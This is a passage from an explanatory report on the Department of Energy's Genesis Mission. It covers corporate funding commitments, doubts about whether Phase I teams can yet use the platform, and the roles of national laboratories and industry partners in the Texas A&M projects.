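On 22 July the Department of Energy announced more than $800 million in commitments from companies through the Genesis Mission Consortium, and by October the total was $2.4 billion. Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI account for $1.7 billion of this, according to Wilkinson. An even split among the mission's 297 projects would give each about $8 million in tools and credits, more than ten times the largest Phase I award. But the commitments are to the Consortium as a whole, and a team can't count on receiving any particular share.

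### Whether the teams can use the platform yet

DOE first showed the platform in public at its July summit, after several delays. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a demonstration video and reports that around 278 teams "will gain access". *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Platform Demo at Technology Summit* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the video was pre-recorded. A recording can show what designers intend, but it is weak evidence that hundreds of teams could log in and work.

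Later news has mostly been about the mission's growth. In November, Gil described to Zhang a vision of an "Internet of Science". EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reports that Nvidia has committed computing resources and expertise. Neither confirms that Phase I teams are using the platform. Some teams may have had partial access, since the Lux supercomputer is running and a basic version of the platform is due by the end of the year. As of early December, none of the four Texas A&M teams had publicly reported using the platform.

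A delay would matter because the awards are short. If a project began on 22 July and its team got access on 1 January, the team would have only three weeks before the six-month review, and would need some of that time to learn the system and move its data. The university's own computers could be most valuable here, because teams could start on them without waiting for DOE and move to the platform later if they needed larger machines or commercial models.

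### What the partners add

The laboratories bring specialist knowledge that would be hard to replace with more computing power. Argonne's engineers developed SAM, so they are well placed to recognise a bad input file. Argonne's mathematicians have the main computing roles in Karthein's project. MIT provides a second apparatus, which the team needs to test whether its software works on more than one kind of experiment.

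Lawrence Berkeley's contribution to Chu's project is probably related to its expertise in microbial DNA. Pacific Northwest's role in Perez's project is less clear, because Texas A&M doesn't describe a separate task for the laboratory's investigator.

Companies can offer a realistic test of whether anyone would use the result. The U.S. Department of Energy counted 157 companies among the 342 institutions in the mission's July selection, more than any other kind of institution.

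Among the Texas A&M projects, SHIELD has the most to gain from its industrial partners. Oklo and Westinghouse have reactor designs, past analyses and engineers who do this work professionally. The university could build the software without the two companies, but it would struggle to show that SHIELD saves a nuclear company time.
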